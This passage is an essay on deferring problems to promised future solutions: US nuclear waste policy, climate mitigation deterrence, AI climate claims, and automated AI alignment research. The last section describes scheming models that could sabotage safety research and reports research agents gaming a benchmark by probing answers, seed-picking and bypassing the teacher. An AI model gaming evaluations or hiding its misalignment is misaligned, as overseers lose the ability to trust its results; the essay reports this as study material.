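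The NRC answered in 1984 with five "Waste Confidence" findings. It had reasonable assurance that a mined repository was technically feasible and that at least one would be available by 2007–2009, when two reactor licences were due to expire. It was also confident that operators would manage the waste safely until then, that fuel could stay in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired, and that extra storage would be available if needed.

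These findings applied to every reactor, so an opponent at a licensing hearing could not argue that a particular plant's waste might have nowhere to go.

### How the date moved

| Year | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
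| 2014 | No finding in the rule | Studied for 60 years, for another 100, and indefinitely |

The NRC reviewed the findings in 1999 and saw no need to change them. In 2002 Congress approved a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's objection. The Department of Energy applied for permission to build it in 2008. Participants in the hearing raised 318 objections, and the licensing boards agreed to hear all but 17. In 2010 a new administration moved to withdraw the application.

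The NRC updated its findings because it expected many applications for new reactors. It assumed that the Yucca Mountain repository would not be built, dropped the date by which it expected a repository to be available, and doubled the period for which it considered storage safe.

"When necessary" meant by the time storage at the plants was no longer safe, so no year could prove the prediction wrong. If there were still no repository in 2060 but the storage seemed fine, a repository would not yet be necessary. The NRC was more honest to drop a date it could no longer support than to invent a third one. But the 1977 policy had made licensing depend on confidence in future disposal, and the NRC remained confident after losing both the date and the only site.

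### What the courts required

Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and the appeals court struck it down in June 2012. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) wrote that the NRC seemed to have "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

The ruling rested on a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can skip studying the severity only if the chance of harm is "remote and speculative", in effect zero. "Reasonable assurance" that a repository will open doesn't make the chance of failure nearly that low, since someone could be reasonably sure and still see a 10% chance that it won't. The NRC therefore had to study what would happen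 if no repository ever opened. In terms of the earlier cost model, it had judged only the chance that the solution would arrive and had left out the cost of it never arriving.

The court found similar gaps in the NRC's case for longer storage. Plants keep newly removed fuel in deep pools of water, and some pools had leaked into groundwater. The NRC said the leaks had done negligible harm to health. Sentelle replied that the particular sites or luck might explain this, and that past leaks were little evidence of what leaks would do over thirty more years. The NRC had also estimated the likelihood of a pool fire without examining its consequences.

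The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no final licences for new reactors and no licence renewals for two years, according to its *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage* (2014). Its staff continued to review applications, and reactors already licensed kept running.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended the halt with its 2014 rule, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, which dropped the name "waste confidence" and replaced the five findings with a study of three storage periods. One of these periods is indefinite and assumes that no repository ever opens. Including it was a real improvement, because the agency finally described an outcome it had previously assumed would not happen. But the rule also removed what was left of the 1977 condition, since licensing no longer depended on a finding that a repository would open by any date.

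States and environmental groups sued again and lost. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit accepted three assumptions behind the study: that operators will empty the pools within 60 years of a reactor's licence ending, that someone will replace the dry casks (the steel and concrete containers that hold older fuel) every hundred years after that, and that institutions will keep looking after the fuel forever.

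The NRC conceded that a failure of those institutions would be "catastrophic", but it called the chance "remote". This is plausible for the next few decades but much harder to believe for the life of the waste. If the chance of failure is 5% in each century, the institutions have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

The judges held that the NRC's predictions were reasonable enough for a court to defer to. They did not endorse the policy, and they told critics to take their disagreement to Congress.

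### The American position in 2026

The United States still has no permanent disposal site for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel (Joule Post, *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026*, 2026). The deadline set in 1990 passed at the end of 2025.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to narrow its environmental reviews. It would keep its existing conclusions about stored fuel so that applicants could rely on them without repeating the analysis, according to slides from a public meeting (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Executive Order 14300*, 2026). The agency expected to publish the final rule in December. The lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock explain in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) that reviews would leave out effects that are "remote in time" or beyond the agency's power to prevent. Many possible harms from spent fuel are remote in time. The storage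 study would still cover them, but the rule would give the NRC less reason to look at them again. Kriha and colleagues expect legal challenges if the NRC adopts the rule as proposed.

### A stricter test in Britain

A British commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers had taken a different view in 1976. The Flowers Report, officially *Nuclear Power and the Environment*, opposed any commitment to a large nuclear programme until someone had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that there was a method of containing the waste safely for the indefinite future. The commission was confident that people would find a solution, but thought it "irresponsible and morally wrong" to commit later generations to nuclear power on a massive scale before anyone had shown that one existed.

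This would have postponed the large programme rather than starting it and dealing with its risk later. It was also fairly moderate, because it let existing reactors run and did not rule out building a few more.

However, the Flowers test required only proof that waste could be disposed of safely, not assurance that it would be. If a disposal method had been convincingly demonstrated in 1985, Britain could have passed the test, built dozens of reactors and still failed to agree on a site. Britain never built the large programme, mainly because of cost and weak demand for electricity, and it has no repository. In 2011 its government declared itself satisfied that arrangements for the waste from new reactors would exist, much as the NRC had done, and construction has since begun.

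### Finland's repository

Finland also deferred the same risk, running reactors for decades before it had anywhere to bury the waste. But in 1983 its government set a schedule to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal in 2020. Finnish law gave the host municipality a veto, and Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to take the repository. Construction of the repository, Onkalo, began 22 years before the government licensed it, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

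Onkalo received its licence on October 22, 2026. Posiva, the company that built it, calls the licence the world's first for the disposal of spent fuel in its announcement, *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). Workers will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them in bedrock tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground.

Disposal has not started. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the Finnish nuclear regulator must first inspect the facility, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule. Joule Post expects the first disposal in the first half of 2027. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, burying them all will take at least 55 years, and Posiva expects disposal to continue until the 2120s.

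Even Finland's spent nuclear fuel repository ran late. The ministry wanted the regulator's opinion on the operating license by the end of 2023 but got it in August 2026. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had by then spent more than 250 person-years on the project. Despite the time pressure, the government did not approve the license before receiving the opinion.

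Finland had an easier task than the United States. It has five reactors, and its Onkalo repository will hold about 7% as much spent fuel as the United States has already accumulated. Posiva's chief executive counts a stable society and a predictable environment among the conditions that made the licence possible.

Onkalo is good evidence that the NRC was right that nuclear waste can be disposed of safely. A regulator has now examined a complete design in detail and found it safe enough to operate. Nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years, so the finding still depends on models of rock, clay and copper, and Posiva has to update its long-term safety case within ten years. American evidence also supports the NRC's view. NRC staff finished their technical review of Yucca Mountain in 2015 and found that the proposal met the safety requirements except two, on land ownership and water rights.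 Nevada disputed the science, and no hearing settled its objections.

The NRC's prediction that reactor waste would be disposed of was wrong. Adoption was the condition for a future solution that failed, because the project stopped when an administration withdrew its support. Better technology would have done little to help.

### The case that waiting was sound

Spent fuel in storage has done little known harm in the United States. It is solid and stays in a known place, where guards and inspectors watch it. Operators have moved much of the older fuel from pools to dry casks, which need no pumps to keep them cool. Waiting also makes disposal easier in one respect, because the fuel gives off less heat as it ages.

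Stopping new licences in 1977 would also have had drawbacks. Dozens of American reactors opened after that year. Without them, utilities would probably have burned more coal, and pollution from coal kills people every year. On this reading, the NRC was right to keep licensing reactors despite its bad prediction, because storage worked well enough as a fallback.

The record is less reassuring about the distant future. Suppose 70 sites have each stored fuel for 40 years without a serious release, for a total of 2,800 site-years. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below one release per 930 site-years. The same sites would add 7,000 site-years over the next century, so the clean record would be compatible with about seven serious releases in that time. The true number may well be zero, but showing that takes an engineering argument about casks as well as a good record.

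### What later generations are owed

Waste policy explicitly includes a duty to later generations. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set up the American repository programme, calls for precautions to protect health and the environment "for this or future generations". A 1997 international convention on spent fuel requires countries to try to avoid harming later generations more than they would allow people today to be harmed, and to aim not to leave them "undue burdens". Finland's environment minister described safe disposal as a "responsibility across generations" when the government licensed Onkalo.

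Storage has so far met the first part of that duty, which concerns safety. The American record is much worse on the second part, which concerns work and money, because the people who will replace the casks in 2120 will not have used the electricity.

One reply is that the present generation can leave money along with the waste. Suppose new casks cost $1 billion every hundred years. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, $55 million set aside today would cover that cost indefinitely. At 1%, it would take about $590 million. Either sum is small compared with the value of the electricity, so in principle the waste need not burden later generations unfairly. But someone has to set up the fund, and every later government has to refrain from spending it on other things.

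Until 2014, US customers of nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward a repository, and the fund now holds more than $40 billion. The government had agreed to start taking the spent fuel in 1998 but did not, so the utilities sued. Taxpayers, including some born after the NRC made its first finding, have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages.

Another argument for waiting is that later generations may want to reuse the fuel or may find a better way to dispose of it, and fuel in a sealed repository is hard to retrieve. This argument has some merit, but every generation can make it. Another thirty years of storage will usually look cheaper and less controversial than choosing a site, so delays that are each reasonable on their own can continue indefinitely.

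The burden also falls unevenly among people alive today. The Prairie Island Indian Community lives beside one of the two plants whose licences set the original date, and the temporary storage there has no end date. Moving the fuel to Yucca Mountain would have relieved the community but imposed the waste on Nevada, which had refused it. Finland largely avoided this problem by asking for consent first.

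The NRC could have handled the deferral of waste disposal better by setting a deadline. In 1984 it could have announced that it would license no more reactors after 2000 unless a repository had a site and a construction permit. Operators and politicians would then have had sixteen years' notice and a reason to get one approved. The licensing halt after the 2012 ruling suggests that such a condition would have been tolerable, since existing reactors kept running throughout, although few companies were trying to build new ones at the time.

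## Climate policy and the promise of later technology, including AI

In climate policy, the promise of a later solution can change how much damage people do in the meantime. A government that expects cheap machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air in 2060 has less reason to cut emissions today. Researchers call it "mitigation deterrence" when the expectation of a future technology weakens present efforts to cut emissions ("mitigation"). The worry is that governments will follow only half of advice like that of the economists in 1996, putting off the cuts without starting work on clean technology.

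### A new technology for each new target

McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, a 2020 article, traced how governments have expressed their climate goals since 1992 and which technologies people were promising at each stage:

| Climate talks | Form of the goal | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon, nuclear power |
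| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Keep carbon dioxide below a set concentration | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Removing carbon dioxide from the air |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C | More kinds of removal, and possibly reflecting sunlight |

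Most of these technologies delivered much less than people had hoped. Britain's nuclear revival of the 1990s produced one more power station. Carbon capture was supposed to cut a fossil-fuel plant's emissions by up to 90%, but it barely got beyond research facilities. Companies could describe a new coal or gas plant as "CCS-ready", meaning that carbon capture and storage could be added later, although adding it was optional and the plant began emitting at once. McLaren and Markusson say this description helped such plants get built.

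McLaren and Markusson find that each technology entered policy as a way to meet a target more cheaply. As other emissions cuts fell behind schedule, the technology became necessary to meet the target. Waiting creates a similar dependence in the earlier cost model.

### How future removal permits emissions now

The most important of these promises was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take in carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and the operator captures and buries the gas. If everything works, this leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than before.

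Few power stations used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) when it entered the computer models that researchers use to find the cheapest way of meeting a climate target. Suppose the world can emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes a temperature limit, and currently emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall by the same amount each year, they have to reach zero in 20 years. If a modeller assumes that BECCS will later remove 200 billion tonnes, the world can emit 600 billion tonnes first, so emissions can take 30 years to reach zero.

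Discounting makes later removal look cheap. At a 5% discount rate, removing a tonne for $200 in 45 years has a present value of about $22, so a model selects it over a cut that costs $60 now. If the removal never happens, the world will have emitted 50% more than its limit allowed, and it will be too late to make the earlier cuts.

According to McLaren and Markusson, BECCS was also easier to model than other kinds of removal. As emissions kept rising, assuming large removals later soon became almost the only way to make a model meet the target.

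In 2016 the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *Science* that governments should plan on the assumption that large-scale carbon dioxide removal won't work. They warned that if governments rely on it and it fails, much of the harm will fall on poor communities that emitted very little.

Modellers reasonably reply that their results are conditional. They show the cheapest path if society wants to stay below 2°C at the lowest cost and if removal works at the assumed price. Politicians, they add, chose the target and then delayed. Some removal is probably necessary anyway, since nobody has a cheap way to eliminate all emissions from farming and aviation. McLaren and Markusson accept that scientists often make these promises in good faith. But the conditions are easily lost by the time a minister cites the results, so they ask modellers to show what happens if a technology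 works less well than expected, and to include scenarios in which warming never exceeds the limit.

The world still removes far less carbon dioxide than climate models assume it will later. *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Noah Gordon's essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, notes that recent models assume removal will grow about a thousandfold in two or three decades. In 2024 an international assessment put removal by newer methods, including BECCS and machines that filter the air, at about 1.3 million tonnes a year, which the world emits in about 17 minutes. Planting and managing forests removed far more, around 2 billion tonnes a year.

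A thousandfold increase in carbon dioxide removal over 25 years means growth of about 32% a year. Solar power has grown that much since the mid-1990s, so it isn't impossible. But people buy solar panels for the electricity, whereas removing carbon dioxide earns nothing unless a government or a voluntary buyer pays for it.

### AI as the next promise

Earlier promises of future technology were used to justify slower emissions cuts. Some technology leaders now accept a temporary rise in emissions because they expect AI to make up for the damage.

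In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel", but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI", Jacobin reported. Huang mentioned solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power as possibilities but did not say which technology would bring the improvement. Eric Schmidt had gone further in 2024, saying the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. In an essay that year, Sam Altman listed fixing the climate among the triumphs he expected from AI.

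Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might design a perfect battery, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes it will advance carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.

Crusoe's *AI is a climate risk and climate solution but mostly a solution* presents AI as an investment in which the world risks an extra 1–2% of global emissions for possible cuts of "tens of percentage points" from breakthroughs such as fusion. Crusoe builds data centres, so it profits if people accept this argument.

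On these figures the bet looks good. If the extra computing adds 2% to emissions and the breakthroughs would cut them by 20%, it breaks even at a 10% chance of success. But the calculation assumes that the breakthroughs require all the extra computing. If a twentieth of it is enough for research on fusion and batteries, the other 95% of the emissions bring no climate benefit. Crusoe could answer that chatbots and coding tools pay for the development of the models that scientists use. This is plausible for general-purpose models, which have recently solved famous problems in mathematics, but less so for small specialised systems that forecast the weather or help run a power grid.

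### What AI emits and what it could save

AI and data centres cause about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and will use about twice as much power by 2030.

Emissions from American data centres could grow quickly. The 400 largest caused about 28.3 million tons of emissions in one year (PBS News, *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year*, 2026), more than Denmark emitted. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) adds that this figure dates from before the AI boom had really begun. Data centres now in planning could add as much as 662 million tons a year, equal to 45% of the American power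 industry's emissions, according to Nelder's newsletter *TT#15* (2026). This is an upper limit, since developers often propose more than they build.

*Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports that by October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants that would supply data centres directly, without waiting for a grid connection. If all of them ran at 80% of capacity and released 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 320 million tonnes a year.

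In 2025 the IEA and a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern each estimated how much AI might save. The figures are in billions of tonnes a year, for 2035:

| Estimate | Emissions from AI or data centres | Savings from AI | What the savings assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 0.3 to 0.5 | About 1.4 | Organisations widely adopt AI applications that already exist |
| Stern and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.6 | 3.2 to 5.4 | AI makes wind and solar power more productive and speeds the switch to alternative proteins and cleaner vehicles |

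Both estimates are favourable to AI, but they describe what could happen with widespread adoption, and the IEA warned that nothing then under way would ensure this. On the IEA's figures, AI would need to achieve 21% to 36% of the possible savings to offset data centres' emissions in the same year.

The savings also arrive later than the emissions. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* points out that a tonne emitted today uses up part of the budget immediately. Suppose data centres emit 0.3 billion tonnes a year for ten years, and the full savings of 1.4 billion tonnes a year then begin. If the data centres keep emitting at the same rate, the net saving is 1.1 billion tonnes a year, which offsets the first decade's 3 billion tonnes in under three years. If only a tenth of the savings appear, they never offset those emissions, because the data centres still emit more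 each year than AI saves. Even if the full savings appear, as MIT Sloan (2026) notes in a press release, later savings don't undo the harm that the extra warming has already caused.

AI may affect the climate most by making the economy grow. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, weigh AI's emissions against its benefits, and MIT Sloan reports their conclusion that even a modest boost to growth could add far more warming than AI's own emissions. If AI raised growth by half a percentage point a year, the economy after 25 years would be about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been. If each dollar of output still caused the same emissions, emissions would also be about 13% higher, compared with the 0.5% that AI accounts for now. A richer world could afford to cut emissions faster, but it would have to choose to. Sterman and Turliuk think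 the world can still hold warming below 2°C if governments adopt strong policies, including a meaningful carbon price.

### Weak evidence for many industry claims

Joshi, an analyst, worked with environmental campaign groups to collect the most prominent claims that AI will benefit the climate and check the evidence behind them. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources such as company websites.

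A claim without a citation may still be true, and a count like this gives a careful estimate of global savings the same weight as a line of marketing. The title also leaves little doubt about the campaigners' position. But most of the companies didn't show their reasoning, which they should be able to do if they ask the public to accept higher emissions now.

Joshi also found that most of the claims concerned older, specialised kinds of AI, whereas most of the growth in electricity use will come from consumer chatbots and similar tools. He found no case of these tools leading to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions. This could change, because general-purpose models have become much better at research since the review appeared in February 2026. For now, a company can't justify a data centre for chatbots by citing the emissions that specialised AI saves at a wind farm.

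### The case for the defence

Ted Nordhaus founded the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems. In *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026), he argues that growing demand for electricity speeds up clean power, whether or not AI invents anything. American utilities built most of their nuclear plants when demand was rising quickly after the Second World War. Over the past 15 years, expanding grids in China, India and elsewhere have driven the worldwide spread of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

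The mechanism is sound, and data-centre companies are rich enough to do for newer technologies what subsidies did for solar panels. But this works only if they buy clean power. Haq, who leads the clean-energy group CleanEcon, notes that more than 1,700 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects were waiting to connect to American grids in 2025. Developers are proposing off-grid gas plants to avoid the same queues. Rising demand will help clean power much more if grid operators can connect clean projects faster.

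The investor Andrew Beebe makes a different case in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). Beebe concedes that AI's carbon emissions are a serious problem. Google's emissions rose by more than 50% in five years, although it worked harder than its peers to find clean power. Beebe also has money at stake. Latitude Media's *AI fueled geothermal and the edge of the possible* reports that Beebe led a $30 million investment in Zanskar, which uses AI to find geothermal energy.

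### A working AI that few people used

Aircraft leave trails of ice cloud called contrails, which trap heat, especially at night. They probably cause more warming than any other single effect of flying. Pilots can often avoid making them by flying slightly higher or lower, but this requires predicting where the air is cold and humid enough for contrails to last.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-week test of an AI contrail forecast on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe in early 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to a treatment or control group. When the system predicted a strongly warming contrail on a treatment flight, it offered the dispatcher, who plans the flight, an alternative route. The researchers then used satellite images to see which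 flights had left contrails.

The 112 flights that followed the new plans closely made 62% fewer contrails, measured by distance, than the control group. Across all 1,232 eligible flights, the reduction was only 11.6%, because dispatchers chose the new plan 15.4% of the time. Fuel use did not differ significantly.

The 11.6% figure is more reliable because random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable. The 62% could be too high, since dispatchers may have picked the new plans for flights on which contrails were easy to avoid.

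The trial supports both sides. An AI system did something useful for the climate at little apparent cost, and most of the claims in Joshi's review have less evidence behind them. But most of the potential benefit depended on busy people who were free to ignore the cleaner route. Sankar and colleagues point out that the low uptake partly reflects the design of their trial, and that an airline could make the cleaner route the default. Google's *Operation Blue Skies* announces a larger trial across a whole flight corridor, with government backing.

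Contrails are also unusually well suited to a later fix because they last only minutes or hours. An airline that starts avoiding them in 2035 will stop their warming almost at once. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if people wait until 2035 to cut emissions, what they emitted in the meantime will still be there.

### Invention and politics

Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, argues that the world already has most of the technology it needs, that solar and wind power are cheap, and that the main obstacles are fossil-fuel interests and a lack of political will. Dotson, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, adds that waiting for AI would lead to more emissions. In the article's illustration for the United States, cutting emissions late leads to more than four times as much carbon dioxide as starting now.

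That figure depends on a very long delay. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line over 25 years, the total equals 12.5 years of emissions at today's rate. Waiting ten years before starting the same decline raises the total to 22.5 years' worth, or 1.8 times as much. The total would quadruple only if a country waited about 37 years. A ten-year wait still adds substantially to emissions, but someone who expects AI to provide the needed technology within a decade is proposing a much shorter delay than the one in Dotson's example.

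Dotson also draws too sharp a distinction between invention and politics. Chemists' substitutes for CFCs made the ozone treaty easier to carry out, and cheap solar panels have attracted buyers who care little about the climate. If AI produced a battery costing a tenth of today's price, many political objections to clean power would weaken.

AI would have much more trouble with problems such as the grid queues, where the equipment exists but getting permission to connect it is difficult. Jacobin's essay similarly argues that even if AI makes great discoveries well before 2050, political change may come too slowly to prevent severe warming. Haq proposes using AI on those obstacles too. It might, for example, speed up the studies that grid operators do before connecting a new plant, but it could not make a town accept a new power line.

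### Do promises really reduce present effort?

Mitigation deterrence is certain in climate models, since a modeller who adds cheap future removal gets a path with smaller cuts now. The evidence that it affects governments is much weaker. McLaren and Markusson rely on a sequence of events, mostly in Britain, in which promises appeared and adequate cuts did not follow. But cuts are expensive and unpopular, so governments might have delayed anyway and welcomed whatever promise was available. McLaren and Markusson themselves describe the influence as running in both directions. Their list of promises also leaves out solar panels, which did become cheap and widespread.

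The "CCS-ready" power stations are better evidence because the expected technology was part of the case for building them. For stronger evidence, researchers would need to compare governments or companies that expected a technology with similar ones that did not.

The evidence on AI has the same gap. Joshi reports that most big technology companies are moving away from their own climate targets, and that American utilities blame data centre demand when they miss theirs. This shows that data centres are raising emissions, but competition for customers would probably have led companies to build them even if nobody had claimed that AI would fix the climate.

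A company's spending on clean power now is a fairer test of whether it is using the promise of AI as an excuse. If avoiding each tonne of emissions from the proposed off-grid gas plants cost $100, avoiding all 320 million tonnes would cost $32 billion a year. That is about 4% of the $745 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on data centres in 2026, according to Heatmap. At that price, a company that believes AI will eventually solve climate change could build its data centres and cut their emissions too.

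## Using AI to do the safety research for later AI

AI companies plan to use AI to make later AI systems safe. The results of this research are much harder to check than an AI-designed battery, which people can test without trusting the AI that designed it. Adoption should be easier than in climate policy, since a company can apply the research to its own models.

### A chain of successors

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Four of its researchers, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a typical version of the plan:

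1. A company builds an AI system that can do useful alignment research, and confirms that the system is not scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of the system work with human researchers to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming.
4. If that probability is low enough, the company puts the successor to work, partly on aligning the next system.
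5. The process repeats, with AI doing more of the research each time, until it reaches superintelligence.

Under this plan, people align the first system, and each system then has to align only a slightly more capable successor, so people never have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

Each step is small, but there may be many. If the chance of approving a misaligned successor is 2% at each handover, the chance of approving at least one over ten handovers is about 18%. A later system might catch an earlier mistake, but a scheming system would have no reason to report its own misalignment.

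The plan goes back to a March 2022 post in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. He called the first trusted research system a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the team later collapsed, and Leike now leads similar work at Anthropic.

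### Why it might work, and how it could fail

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason to use AI for safety research. AI is starting to speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of people working at human speed.

Carlsmith also argues that the plan is easier for people than solving the whole problem themselves. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned system as skilled as a top human researcher, and copies of that system could do the remaining work much faster.

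The plan could fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. If the AI is scheming, it could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. The company may not give the work enough time, computing power or staff. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough.

Some types of research are harder to judge than others. A project may have a score to improve, such as how often a model lies in a test. Other projects resemble ordinary science, where researchers can test an explanation with another experiment. Carlsmith calls the remaining research "conceptual", because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. People have a poor record of reaching agreement that way, and a strategy for making superintelligence safe is largely conceptual.

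Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also train an AI without the latest results in string theory and test whether physicists from other fields can use it to reproduce those results.

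### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People who supervise an AI smarter than themselves will sometimes give it wrong answers to learn from. Researchers can imitate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The teacher was a small language model, and the student was about eight times larger. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

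gap recovered = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student instead learns from the weak model's answers and is right 70% of the time, it has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23%. The nine agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97%. In the example above, the student would be right 79.4% of the time with the agents' method and 64.6% with the researchers'.

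If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, so a company could easily run hundreds of them.

The agents also gamed the test in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher.
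- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although the student was supposed to predict this.
- Some agents tried many random starting points for training and kept the luckiest.
- Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught cheating. But the agents could submit to the same test as often as they liked, so the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

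Tests on new material better show what the agents achieved. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, still twice what the human-tuned methods recovered. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only one idea and suspect that they scored the answers too simply, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on large models, though nobody has shown that the methods work on them either.

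### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In the second experiment, in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Each problem already had public benchmarks.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks.

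The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90% closed three quarters of the gap. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

| Test | Result for the best methods |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents were trying to improve | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem |
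| A benchmark the agents never saw | Better than the untrained model on all ten problems |
| Conversations with an AI that tries to provoke bad behaviour | Safer in almost every test |
| Models up to 4.7 times larger | The improvement remained |

The range in the first row comes from Anthropic's summary of the study. Sycophancy, the problem behind the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, had one of the weakest results, at about 26%.

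For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each of the seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents tried about 150 methods per problem and reported the best, while the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The best of many scores is also likely to be partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high.

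The figures for deception are also easy to misread. Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that the agents closed with the 20% that people closed, but the 20% is an average across six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents scored similarly in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. This suggests that agents need little help finding methods once someone has defined the problem and supplied good tests.

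The choice of tests mattered a great deal. In one trial, agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the documents it was reading, but they had only one benchmark to improve. They closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second benchmark for the same problem and −12% on a third, where the model got worse.

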